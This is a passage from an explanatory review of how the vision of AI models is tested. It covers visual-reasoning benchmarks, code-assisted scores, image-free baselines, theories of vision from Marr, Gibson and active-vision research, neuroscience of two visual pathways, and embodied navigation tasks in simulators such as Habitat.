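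Chen and colleagues blame what they call a verbalization bottleneck. In their view, current models turn the picture into something like a description and then reason about the description. Such a description can convey "a red car on a road" well, but not the exact bend of a curve.

One experiment fits this explanation. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers, a method that tends to produce longer and better organised reasoning in words. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on the tracking puzzles, which are the hardest to put into words, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The experiment covers only one model, and the drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped with tracking.

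However, the design of these models doesn't force them to work from a description. Zhang and colleagues point out that the encoder's output stays available while the model writes its reasoning, so the model could in principle look back at a different part of the picture at every step. They built a benchmark, ActiveVision, to test whether models do this.

ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five pictures each. The tasks include following a chain of arrows, counting the loops in a tangle, and finding every copy of an irregular shape. A program first draws each puzzle with random positions, outlines and curves, so that no short description captures what matters. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture, in which the arrows might become stones linked by footprints. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. The best model without tools, GPT-5.5,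 scored 10.6%.

On three tasks that require listing what lies along a path, most of the models' answers had gone wrong by the first or second step, and none was completely right. The errors therefore don't seem to come from gradually losing track. When counting, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the number grew. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 only a little. Its highest reasoning setting raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% but cost nearly a hundred times as much per picture as using no reasoning.

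### Rising scores and the use of code

BabyVision scores have risen quickly since January 2026, partly because many models are now tested with a tool that runs code they write. In July, Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published results for several companies' models with access to Python. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported scores with and without a code interpreter.

| Model | Without code | With code | Source |
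|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 | | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |
| GPT-5.5 | | 83.6 | Kimi |
| Kimi K3 | | 85.7 | Kimi |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9 | Kimi |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5 | Kimi |

Claude Fable 5 has the highest of these scores, 90.5% with code, which is within four points of the adults' average, but the highest score without code, 65.7%, is still far below that average.

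Code can't account for the whole rise, because even without code, Qwen3.8-27B scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size. The newer model may see better, or it may have had more training on this kind of puzzle. These explanations are hard to distinguish with a public benchmark whose puzzle types are well known.

The scores with code should be interpreted differently. Given a maze printed in black on white, a model can write a short program that marks every dark pixel as wall, spreads out from the entrance through the light pixels, and reports which exit it reaches. The model has to recognise that the picture is a maze and choose a suitable program, but its answer doesn't show that it can follow the path itself, just as measuring two lines with a ruler doesn't show that a person can judge length by eye.

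This makes no difference to a user who just wants the maze solved, but it matters when the picture is messy and the program makes mistakes, because someone then has to look at the result and notice them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving models a programming environment for the ActiveVision pictures. GPT-5.5's score rose from 10.6% to 37.6%, and Claude Fable 5's from 3.5% to 50.6%. The gains are large, but both scores are far below the same models' BabyVision scores with code.

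One picture showed a net of beads and strands on cobblestones, and the task was to count the regions it enclosed. For a connected net whose strands don't cross, the number of regions is the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. GPT-5.5 used this formula and wrote a program to find the beads and strands by colour. The program made errors because of the cracks between the stones, finding only 67 of the 77 strands and 56 of the 68 beads. The model answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12, but the correct count was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. In a picture of a garden maze, a program misidentified a shadowed hedge as an open corridor, and Claude accepted the path it drew through the hedge.

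According to Zhang and colleagues, a glance at the program's output would have exposed the error. A high score on clean puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model sees well if it can use code. The same score on messy pictures would be stronger evidence, because the model would have to catch its program's mistakes. Developers could make their results much easier to interpret by always publishing both scores, as Qwen did for its newest model.

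### Inferring what the picture does not show

All these puzzles can in principle be solved by looking carefully enough. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that also require inferring what happened earlier, what will happen next, what would fit where, or what somebody intends. They rejected a question if enlarging part of the picture would make the answer obvious. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, of which 522 passed three rounds of review, 288 about photographs and 234 about videos.

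One photograph shows a stop sign and the sign above a Walmart store. If the letter T fell straight down, would it land on the stop sign? The correct answer is no, because the two line up in the photograph but the stop sign isn't directly below the letter. GPT-6 Astra answered yes and gave their vertical alignment as the reason.

Twenty people scored 93.1% on the benchmark, which came out in October 2026. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The models answered in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checked each answer against a list of required points. Guo and colleagues had models from two other companies regrade a sample of the answers, and the graders agreed on more than 95% of them. Answers about people's thoughts and motives are less certain than answers about falling letters, and Guo and colleagues treat the results on thoughts and motives as agreement with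 their annotators, not as facts about the people in the videos.

They also sorted the 8,573 failed first attempts of 24 models by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as mistaking which way something faces or whether it would fit, even though the benchmark was supposed to exclude questions of pure perception. Another 41% involved something the scene only implied, such as a missed clue or a misread intention. In only 5% did the model have the facts right but reason from them incorrectly.

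The percentages are less certain than they look, though, because Claude Opus 5 also assigned the causes, and it did so from the question, the reference answer and the model's written answer, without the picture. Suppose a model says that a fish will hit the rocks when it is heading for the sand. The model may have misjudged which way the fish was pointing, or judged it correctly and made a mistake afterwards, and the written answer would be the same in both cases. The analysis is a reasonable guide to what the wrong answers got wrong, but a much less certain one to where the model's error began.

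### Answering without the image

A question about a picture tests vision only if the answer depends on the picture. Anyone can say what colour a ripe banana is without seeing it. A set of questions can also contain patterns that a model can exploit. If the answer to "how many" questions is usually two, a model that always answers "two" will score quite well on those questions.

A direct way to check whether questions require vision is to remove the images. Chen and colleagues cite the work behind MMStar, a 2024 benchmark, in which a model scored 42.9% on the college-level questions in another benchmark, MMMU, without seeing any images. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice with about four options, so guessing would give roughly 25%. A model's score on such a test partly reflects what it knows and how well it guesses, and an improvement in either can be mistaken for better vision.

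Designers have several ways to make it harder for models to answer correctly without using the images. Chen and colleagues kept their questions short and balanced the positions of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues spread the answers to each task evenly over a wide range so that repeating one guess wouldn't help, and GPT-5.5 got 2 of 85 right without the pictures. Wang and colleagues included pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a cat with five legs, so a model that relies on that knowledge will wrongly answer that the cat has four.

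Guo and colleagues asked questions without answer options. When they removed the photographs and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and most of the questions it still answered correctly had only two likely answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. But in this run they told the model not to guess if it lacked information, so 6.6% probably underestimates what a model could score from the text alone. Even so, guessing seems unlikely to account for most of the 53.6%.

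*EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has models mark a region of an image instead of answering in words. For example, a model might have to mark the part of a tool to hold, or the floor a robot could drive on. The score depends mainly on how well the marked region overlaps with one that people drew, so it is very hard to score well without the image. These tasks also test whether a model can locate things, which a class label does not show.

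In a small trial with a simulated robot arm, Shan and colleagues found that such errors also lead to failed grasps. Gemini 3 located the target 80% of the time when the instruction named it plainly ("cookie box"), but 45.5% of the time when the instruction described the same kind of target indirectly, as the red object that the scissors point to. When the arm used the model's finer outlines, it grasped the target 75% of the time with plain instructions and 44% with indirect ones. When the arm received the correct outline, it succeeded 90% of the time with either kind of instruction, so the difference came from how well the model found the object.

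Testing a model without the image doesn't reveal every shortcut. The simple filters that Pinto and colleagues ran on Caltech101 used the photographs, and they scored well because the backgrounds differed between categories. Visual questions can have the same flaw, so a model that needs the image to answer may still be using the wrong part of it.

### Looking again and moving

People solve ActiveVision puzzles by moving their eyes back and forth over the picture, which Zhang and colleagues call active observation. The test is still passive, because a model can process the picture more than once but always gets the same pixels.

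Looking again helps models avoid some errors. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of their questions, using agent programs that let the models inspect the material repeatedly, for example by cropping and enlarging it. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 59.3%. Across the four models, the number of answers that missed the decisive clue fell from 154 to 110. But enlarging an image does not change the viewpoint, and the number of answers that mistook an overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, from 102 to 101.

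Someone standing outside the store could take a few steps to the side and watch the T and the stop sign move apart. In a passive test, the photographer has already chosen the viewpoint. A test designer could ask which way to move for a better view, but a correct answer would not show that the model would think of moving unprompted. Testing this requires a task in which the model controls the camera, such as embodied question answering, where an agent moves around a building to find the answer.

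A passive test also cannot show a model whether its action worked. Another of Guo and colleagues' photographs shows a shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more would fit before the separator. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the last book stands almost against the separator. The reference answer is yes, because the other books can slide along to make room. A grader can only compare the model's prediction with the annotator's. A robot could push the books along and check whether a gap opened. If a book jammed, the robot would have to detect that in the next image and try something else.

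## The case for testing vision through action

A robot that pushes books along a shelf uses its camera to choose a movement and then to see its effect. Supporters of embodied tests regard this as the ordinary use of sight. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) write in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* that computer vision turns images into information, while robotic vision turns images into actions. The idea comes from an older disagreement about what sight is for.

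### Marr and Gibson

The best-known definition of vision comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who wrote in *Vision* (1982) that to see is "to know what is where by looking". He described vision as information processing that turns the light intensities in an image into a description of the world that is useful to the viewer and free of irrelevant detail. In his theory, the system first marks edges and other changes in the image. It then works out the distance and slant of the visible surfaces, and finally describes each object's shape in a way that doesn't depend on the viewpoint.

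A classification score measures part of the "what" in this definition but none of the "where". Marr distinguished naming an object from seeing its shape, partly because of a 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington. She described patients with damage to the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain. Those with damage to the right lobe could recognise a bucket from the side and knew its use, size and weight, but when they saw it from above, they insisted that it couldn't be a bucket. Those with damage to the left lobe often couldn't name an object or explain its use, but they could show that they had seen its shape correctly, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that vision can determine an object's shape even when the viewer doesn't recognise the object.

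In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson invented the word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about knee-high, a height that differs between children and adults. An object affords grasping if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand. A person can grasp a five-inch cube, but a ten-inch one needs a handle. Gibson held that people notice such possibilities before colours or shapes, and that they needn't classify a thing to see what it affords, since the same stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer.

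Gibson wrote that the light reaching the eye specifies that an object is rigid. Marr agreed, but objected that Gibson had vastly underrated how hard it is to extract such information from an image. He thought that only an account of the processing could explain how the viewer does it.

In *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, Edelman (2012) keeps Marr's view that seeing is computation but changes what that computation should produce. He argues that if a system marked every object from a fixed list in a picture of a room, the result would be useless for finding "something to swat a fly with" or for planning an action. In his view, an agent needs sight to provide a range of affordances that suit its body and goals.

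"Useless" is too strong, because a system that finds a newspaper on the list and knows what people do with newspapers has made a good start. It would still have to find out whether it could reach this newspaper and roll it up.

The disagreement affects how researchers should build tests. To test a model against Marr's definition, they can use fixed images and compare the model's estimates of shape and position with measurements. To test affordances, they also have to specify a body. A mug that fits a human hand may be too wide for a small gripper, so "Is this mug graspable?" can have two correct answers for one photograph.

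### Active vision

In the 1980s Ruzena Bajcsy, Yiannis Aloimonos and Dana Ballard argued that vision research had neglected the obvious point that animals move their eyes and heads. In *Active Vision Revisited* (1993), Aloimonos writes that Marr left out the fact that every natural visual system, from insects to humans, controls which images it takes in.

*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces the idea back to the first robots with cameras. In 1971 Barrow and Popplestone suggested that a recognition program could move around an object, or prod it, to decide what it was. Bajcsy's 1988 definition describes a system that chooses what data to collect next based on how it has interpreted the data so far. Ballard listed the advantages of controlling gaze. For example, a robot that keeps its cameras fixed on a cup while it moves can steer its hand relative to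 the cup without first working out where both are in the room.

Aloimonos's central claim is a mathematical one, that some problems have no unique answer for an observer limited to the images supplied, but do have one for an observer who can move. Estimating distance is a simple example. In an ideal camera, an object of width W at distance Z produces an image of width w = fW/Z, where f is a constant of the camera. Measuring w gives one equation with two unknowns, W and Z, so it doesn't determine the distance. With f = 500 pixels, a mug 8 cm wide at half a metre and one 16 cm wide at a metre both produce an image 80 pixels wide.

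Now the camera moves sideways by a known distance b. The image of a stationary object shifts by d = fb/Z, which does not depend on the object's width. If the camera moves 10 cm, the near mug shifts by 100 pixels and the far one by 50. The observer can calculate each mug's distance from its shift, and then its width from the distance.

This argument supports giving the model more than one viewpoint more strongly than it supports letting the model act. A test designer could take both pictures in advance and give the model the distance between the two viewpoints. An active observer can also choose a helpful movement. Fermüller and Aloimonos (1994) admit in *The Synthesis of Vision and Action* that most early work on active vision stayed close to Marr's programme, because it used movement mainly to make the same reconstruction problems solvable.

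Aloimonos later argued, more radically, that a visual system should recover only what its task requires, because a scene contains far too much to describe in full. He cites an estimate that a person whose eyes saw as sharply everywhere as they do at the centre would need a brain weighing about 30,000 pounds. A system that has to avoid obstacles, for example, doesn't need the depth of the whole scene. If it is heading straight for an object at a steady speed, the time left before the collision is the width of the object's image divided by the rate at which that width is growing. If the image is 100 pixels wide and growing by 50 pixels a second, the system will hit the object in two seconds, whatever the object's size or distance.

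Flies seem to rely on a signal of this kind. Marr describes how a housefly lands automatically when the view ahead expands fast enough, probably without representing a surface. Aloimonos reports in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) that his group has built robots that decide whether to go through a door without knowing the opening's absolute size.

Looking around is not always worth the effort. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge a 1992 result by Tsotsos that interpreting a guided series of images takes far less computation than interpreting a single image under some conditions, but not all. One picture is enough to find a knife in plain view, but if the knife is behind a bowl, the robot has to change its viewpoint or move the bowl.

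Sünderhauf and colleagues arrange these abilities in levels. At the lowest level, a system treats each image separately. At higher levels, it combines images over time, then combines images from different viewpoints, then moves the camera to see better, and finally moves objects out of the way. Recorded video is enough to test a system's use of time and viewpoint, as VSI-Bench does with videos of rooms. Only moving the camera and moving objects require a test in which the system acts.

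### Two visual pathways

Evidence from brain damage suggests that recognising and acting rely on partly different parts of the brain. Signals travel along two main routes from the first visual areas of the cortex. The ventral route runs towards the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and is the recognition pathway that DiCarlo and colleagues study. The dorsal route runs up to the parietal lobe. An influential account from the early 1980s linked the ventral route with identifying objects and the dorsal route with locating them. In 1992 Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed instead that the ventral route serves conscious perception and the dorsal route guides movement.

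Their best-known evidence came from a woman known as DF, who could no longer recognise objects by their shape because of carbon monoxide poisoning. Goodale, Milner and colleagues gave her a card and showed her a slot that they could turn to different angles. She was often far off when they asked her to hold the card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post it through the slot, she turned it to nearly the right angle as her hand moved forward. She also couldn't show the width of a block with her finger and thumb, but she opened them by a suitable amount when she reached out to pick it up.

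Critics of classification suspect that vision models can name things they couldn't act on. DF showed the opposite pattern, since she could act on shapes that she couldn't report. People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the parietal lobe, are a closer parallel to what the critics suspect. They can typically recognise an object in front of them, but they misreach for it or shape their hand badly to grasp it.

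Later research has made the division less clean. Brain scans showed that DF also had some damage in the parietal lobe, so her damage was never limited to the ventral route. In 2012 Thomas Schenk used a mirror to show her blocks where there was nothing to touch, and her grip no longer matched their width. He concluded that touch had been making up for what she couldn't see. Goodale, Milner and colleagues then repeated the test with blocks of different widths in the mirror, but always the same width of block behind it. Her grip matched the blocks in the mirror, so it appears to depend on touching something, but she could not have learned the width from touch.

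A disc looks larger when smaller discs surround it. Early studies of healthy people suggested that this illusion affects their judgements of the disc's size but hardly affects how wide they open their hand to grasp it. A larger study by several laboratories, published in 2016, found that it affects both by about the same amount.

The two routes exchange signals, and everyday actions use both. But brain damage can impair recognition and visually guided movement to very different degrees, which would be hard to explain if both depended on a single ability. Studies of patients can't show whether a neural network that has learned to name photographs divides its work in a similar way.

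### A mug on a crowded table

Suppose a robot has to carry a half-full mug of coffee from a crowded table to the sink. The mug stands behind a jug, with its handle turned away from the robot. A classifier correctly labels a picture of the mug as "mug". The table below lists the information missing from that label.

| Missing information | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Distance | The gripper closes too early, or runs into the mug and knocks it over |
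| Pose (upright, tilted or upside down) | The gripper comes in at the wrong angle and the mug slips |
| Direction of the handle | Fingers that should hook the handle close on air |
| Contents | The arm moves too fast or tilts the mug, and the coffee spills |
| What blocks the reach | The arm sweeps the jug off the table |
| Whether the grasp held | The robot travels to the sink with an empty gripper |

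What the robot needs to know about an object also depends on its plan. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier robotics research that compared ways of picking up a mug. The robot needs one description of the mug to wrap its fingers round the body and another to hook the handle. A robot with a wide gripper may never need to find the handle.

Most of the missing information can be tested with photographs. A designer could photograph the table, ask a model how far away the mug is, how it is standing, which way the handle points and what is in the way, and score the answers against measurements. Shan and colleagues already do something similar by having models mark the part of a tool to hold.

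The contents of the mug are harder to judge. If the camera is low, the picture doesn't show the coffee, and the robot has to raise the camera to check for it. The case for action is strongest where the information doesn't exist until the model has done something. For example, there is no grasp to assess until the robot closes its gripper, and a mug that was secure on the table may start to slip halfway to the sink.

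### The argument and its critics

The case for embodied tests comes down to an argument in four steps, although none of these researchers sets it out in exactly this form:

1. Sight serves many functions.
2. A label leaves out most of the information that these functions need.
3. A model can therefore name things well and lack the rest.
4. Acting exposes what is lacking.

Hardly anyone disputes that sight serves many functions. Marr mentions a jumping spider that looks for a red V on another animal's back to tell a mate from prey. But he considered human vision much more general. If one rich description of the scene serves every purpose, researchers could test that description once instead of testing vision separately for each purpose.

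Supporters of active vision reply that no system has the resources to build such a complete description, and that people don't seem to build one. Zhu and colleagues cite recordings of people's eyes as they make tea, which show their gaze moving to the objects needed at each stage. This is a convincing argument against a complete description but a less convincing one against a shared encoder, which can supply partial information to many different policies. The variety of functions is therefore a good reason to test several of them, but it doesn't prove that each needs a separate mechanism.

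A name gives access to a great deal of knowledge, as a defender of labels can point out. Anyone who recognises a mug knows that mugs hold liquid, usually have a handle and fit in a hand. But this is knowledge about mugs in general, and the robot has to pick up a particular mug. Warrington's patients with damage to the right side of the brain knew what a bucket was for and how much it weighed, yet this didn't help them make sense of a bucket seen from above.

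Fermüller and Aloimonos go further and doubt that everyday nouns are a sensible place to start. They argue that even a system that recognised tables 99% of the time would teach researchers little about perception, because it would be built around a category that matters to human language. They underrate names, and so does Gibson. A robot can grasp an object without knowing what it is called, but many actions also require the label. A robot asked for the mug fails if it brings the sugar bowl, however well it grasps it.

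Another objection is that the argument shows that models can name things well while lacking other visual information, without showing that this is common. Many encoders keep some information about position, for example. If encoders that name things better also tend to keep more of everything else, ImageNet accuracy could still be an easy and useful guide to how much they keep overall.

A person or model can have one visual ability and lack another. People with optic ataxia recognise objects that they can't reach for accurately, and in early 2026 models that did well on university-level questions were poor at following a line across a page. These examples don't show how often this happens in the encoders that robots use, which we can only learn by testing the same encoders on both kinds of task.

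The claim that acting exposes what a vision model lacks is the most vulnerable of the four. A robot can drop a mug because its gripper is slippery, and it can reach a goal with very poor vision, as often happened with Majumdar and colleagues' untrained encoder. If a researcher suspects that a model misjudges distance, testing its distance estimates is a more direct check than watching a robot use it to handle objects.

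Supporters can answer that direct questions reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. On the crowded table, the robot needs the distance, the pose, the obstacles and the state of its grasp together, at the right moments, and an error in any of them can ruin the attempt. Errors also have different consequences. Bajcsy and colleagues imagine a detector that recognises knives with 90% success. Someone searching a database would be pleased if nine of the ten pictures returned showed a knife, but a robot that trusted the detector would act on the wrong object one time in ten. They suggest using the detector only to propose where a knife might be, so the robot can look more closely.

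This answer justifies using embodied tests to discover that something is missing, but researchers also need direct questions and probes to identify what it is.

### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) makes the most ambitious proposal for testing through action. DiCarlo, who helped define core object recognition, is one of the 27 researchers who wrote it. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a human judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Zador and colleagues point out that this test leaves out the abilities people share with other animals. When they wrote, machines could beat anyone at chess, but no one had built an effective system that could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces.

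Zador and colleagues propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. They acknowledge that others had proposed similar tests, but argue that researchers can now record animals' movements in detail and simulate realistic bodies on a large scale.

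Zador and colleagues would approach the goal in stages that roughly follow evolution. Almost all animals move towards food and away from threats, so an artificial worm could start by doing the same. Later tests, modelled on flies, fish, rodents and primates, would add skills such as combining sight with smell, returning to a known place and handling objects precisely. Researchers would compare the artificial animal's behaviour with recordings of real ones. In 2022 Zador and colleagues judged that no system was close to passing.

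The proposal tests the whole animal, so the results would not depend on vision alone. A beaver also uses touch, smell and the sound of running water, and an artificial beaver with excellent sight could fail because its paws were clumsy. Researchers could partly correct for this by changing only what the animals see. For example, they might move a landmark and compare how the real and artificial animals alter their routes.

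The test also measures likeness to a real animal rather than skill. Marr notes that a housefly's simple tracking system will sometimes send it after a falling leaf. An artificial fly would have to chase leaves too to be indistinguishable from a real one, and a robot that never made this mistake would fail. This suits a scientist who wants to understand flies, but an engineer who wants a robot to clear the table would do better to measure how often it succeeds.

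### Testing vision and learning vision

People who argue for embodiment often treat two claims as one: that a model must act for researchers to test its vision properly, and that it must act to learn to see. Either could be true without the other. For example, someone may need to live in France to learn good French, but an examiner can test their French in England.

Fellous and colleagues, reporting on a workshop held in August 2025, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. One of their reasons is that the only examples of intelligence everyone agrees on have bodies. This is weak support, because all those examples are also made of living cells, and few people would conclude that cells are necessary. The hypothesis also concerns how to create an intelligent system and does not address how to measure what such a system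 sees.

The tests that Zador and colleagues propose don't require a machine to learn everything by acting, either. They stress that animals are born with most of the skills they need, or acquire them quickly from limited experience, because evolution has already provided much of what they would otherwise have to learn. An artificial squirrel could pass its test whether its designers had built in its skills, trained it on recordings or let it practise in simulated trees.

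Sünderhauf and colleagues likewise treat learning and embodiment as separate kinds of challenge for robotic vision. Researchers can combine them as they like. They can take an encoder trained only on recorded images and test it on a robot, or one trained by controlling a robot and test it on ImageNet.

For their robot tasks, Majumdar and colleagues used frozen encoders that had learned from recorded images and video, without controlling anything. With one of these encoders, the policy succeeded in most of the tabletop trials. This shows that an encoder can become useful for action without having acted, at least on those tasks, and finding this out required an embodied test. The result doesn't show that a whole system can learn to act just by watching, because the policy had learned from demonstrations of the tasks.

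## Early embodied tasks for vision models

Comparing 20 encoders on a robot takes thousands of trials. Trials on real hardware can't run faster than real time, a badly trained policy can damage the robot or hurt somebody, and another laboratory can't recreate exactly the same room. In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) give these among their reasons for training and testing agents in simulation. Most embodied tests from about 2016 to 2022 run in simulators, so what they can reveal about vision depends on what the simulators leave out.

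### Game worlds and scanned houses

A simulator consists of a scene, a virtual camera, a small set of moves, and rules for what happens when the agent touches something. After each move, the program calculates the agent's new position and draws the scene from there. Because the program stores the whole scene, it can also supply information that an ordinary camera doesn't record, such as the exact distance to every visible surface.

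Some of the earliest simulators were adapted video games. ViZDoom (2016) lets a program play the 1990s shooter Doom. The graphics are simple, with enemies drawn as flat pictures. *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) reports that the game can run at up to 200 times real time. DeepMind Lab, also released in 2016, uses the engine of a later shooter, Quake III Arena. An agent in these games has to find its way through mazes and react quickly, but the scenes don't look much like real indoor spaces such as kitchens.

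AI2-THOR (2017) has kitchens, which 3D artists modelled by hand. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 it had 209 scenes and 115 kinds of object. An agent can move the objects and change their state, but the actions are simplified. In ALFRED, a set of household tasks that runs in AI2-THOR, an agent picks up a mug by issuing a "pick up" command. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) explains that the command works whenever the agent is looking at the object and is close enough. It makes no difference which way the handle points or whether the grip would hold.

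In *Gibson Env*, Xia, Zamir and colleagues (2018) instead scanned 572 real buildings and named their simulator after James Gibson. A scan may have only one panoramic photograph for every five to ten square metres, so the program has to compute the views from places in between. It turns the nearest panoramas into clouds of coloured points, projects the points into the new view, and uses a neural network to fill the gaps. A second network alters images from a real camera to resemble the simulated ones, which should help a trained agent work on a real robot.

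The Gibson simulator also has a physics engine, a program that calculates motion and collisions. It keeps the agent from walking through walls and can make it fall down the stairs. A mouse-sized agent can fit through the gap under a door but a person-sized one can't, so the simulator reproduces some of a building's affordances. However, a scan records what a floor looks like but not how slippery it is, and it often distorts or misses small and shiny objects. The furniture is also fixed in place, so an agent can't open a drawer.

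Habitat uses scans from several collections, including Gibson's and Matterport3D, which covers 90 buildings. Its main advantage is speed. Savva and colleagues measured about 4,000 small images a second from one copy of the program and over 10,000 from five copies, compared with about a hundred for the Gibson simulator and tens for AI2-THOR. They found drawing a new image was often quicker than loading a stored one from disk. This speed made it practical to train agents by trial and error for far longer than before.

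### Questions and written routes

In 2018 researchers introduced two tasks that combine movement with language. In one of these, embodied question answering, the agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to answer a question about something in it. *Uni-NaVid* (2024) gives the examples "What color is the bed?" and "What room is the chair located in?" The agent usually has to find the bed to see its color. But an agent that says "white" for every bed will sometimes be right without finding it, so researchers also have to look at where the agent went.

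In the other task, Room-to-Room (R2R), the agent follows written directions through a scanned house. It moves between fixed points, each with a panoramic view. Savva and colleagues describe this kind of movement as teleporting, in jumps of a metre or two. The agent has to match phrases such as "go past the sofa" to what it sees, but it can't get stuck behind furniture.

A later challenge, RxR-Habitat, removed the fixed points. Its agents move 25 centimetres at a time and can collide with things, and the instructions are in English, Hindi or Telugu. Deitke and colleagues report that no team beat the organisers' baseline in 2021. The 2022 winner succeeded on 45.8% of the routes, compared with 13.9% for the baseline. It predicted nearby points that it could walk to, which in effect replaced the fixed points, then chose one as an R2R agent would and walked there.

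### Point-goal navigation

Reaching a point requires neither language nor knowledge of objects. In the version that Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) used for *DD-PPO*, the agent starts at a random spot in a building it has never seen, without a map. Its target is a position relative to the start, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. At every step the agent receives two inputs:

- an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which shows either colour or depth
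- its exact position and heading relative to the start, from an idealised sensor called GPS+Compass, which the agent uses to update the distance and direction of the target

It then chooses one of four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop. The trial succeeds if the agent stops within 20 centimetres of the target. If the agent in the example faces north and nothing is in the way, it needs about six right turns and 45 steps forward. Usually a wall is in the way, and the agent has to find a door.

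Wijmans and colleagues trained the encoder and policy together by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the target along a walkable route, and lost 0.01 points for every step. Success earned it up to 2.5 more points at the end, depending on its SPL.

The agents' performance depended heavily on how long they trained. Mishkin and colleagues trained agents for 5 million steps and found that they did worse than hand-designed programs that build a map and plan a route on it. Savva and colleagues trained agents for 75 million steps and found that they did better than such programs. Wijmans and colleagues then trained agents for 2.5 billion steps, equivalent to 80 years of experience at one step a second.

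They did this in under three days by dividing the work among 64 graphics processors. Each processor had its own copy of the agent, which practised in several buildings at once for up to 128 steps in each round. The processors then averaged the weight changes they had calculated and applied the average to every copy. Some buildings take much longer to draw than others, so once 60% of the processors had finished a round, the rest stopped early.

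The table compares results in buildings that the agents had not trained in.

| Image | Position sensor | Training steps | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Yes | 2.5 billion | 99.9% | 0.959 |
| Colour | Yes | 2.5 billion | 99.1% | 0.929 |
| Colour (Savva and colleagues) | Yes | 75 million | not given | 0.57 |
| Colour | No | 2.5 billion | not given | 0.15 |

An agent can reach an SPL of 0.959 in an unfamiliar building only if it makes almost no wrong turns. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned regularities in how people lay out homes. But the last row shows how much the agents relied on the position sensor. Agents that had the sensor needed vision mainly to find openings and avoid obstacles, and on short routes even blind agents with the sensor do quite well. When the sensor is removed, an agent also has to judge from its images how far it has moved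 and turned, and 2.5 billion steps of training were not enough for that.

The organisers of the yearly Habitat challenge therefore removed the position sensor in 2020. They also added noise to the movements and images and made collisions more realistic. Deitke and colleagues report that the best success rate rose from 28% that year to 96% in 2021. An agent with a perfect position sensor could have reached 99% under the same conditions, so the organisers considered the task solved and discontinued it.

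Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether learning to navigate had produced a useful encoder. They froze the encoder of their colour agent and trained new policies on it for two other tasks, getting as far as possible from the start and visiting as many places as possible. The navigation encoder did far better than an encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs. But only the navigation encoder had been trained on views of simulated houses from a robot's height, and it had been trained on billions of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training task from the effect of the images.

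### Why finding an object stayed harder

In object-goal navigation, the agent must find an object named by a word, such as "chair". Batra and colleagues drew up common rules that require the agent to stop within about a metre of a chair, at a point where the chair is visible. Any chair counts, but SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest route to the nearest one, so an agent that walks past one chair to another succeeds with a low score.

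According to Deitke and colleagues, the best success rate in the Habitat challenge rose from 34% in 2021 to 60% in 2022. Part of the increase probably came from changes to the challenge, which in 2022 used different houses and had six kinds of target instead of 21. In RoboTHOR, a set of room-sized scenes where the targets include alarm clocks and basketballs, the best agent succeeded 65% of the time.

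In the point-goal task with a position sensor, the agent always knows the distance and direction to the target. An agent looking for a bed has to guess where the bedrooms are, search them, and remember where it has already been. Even a perfect searcher would usually have an SPL below 1, because SPL compares its path with the shortest route to the bed, and the searcher doesn't know where the bed is when it starts.

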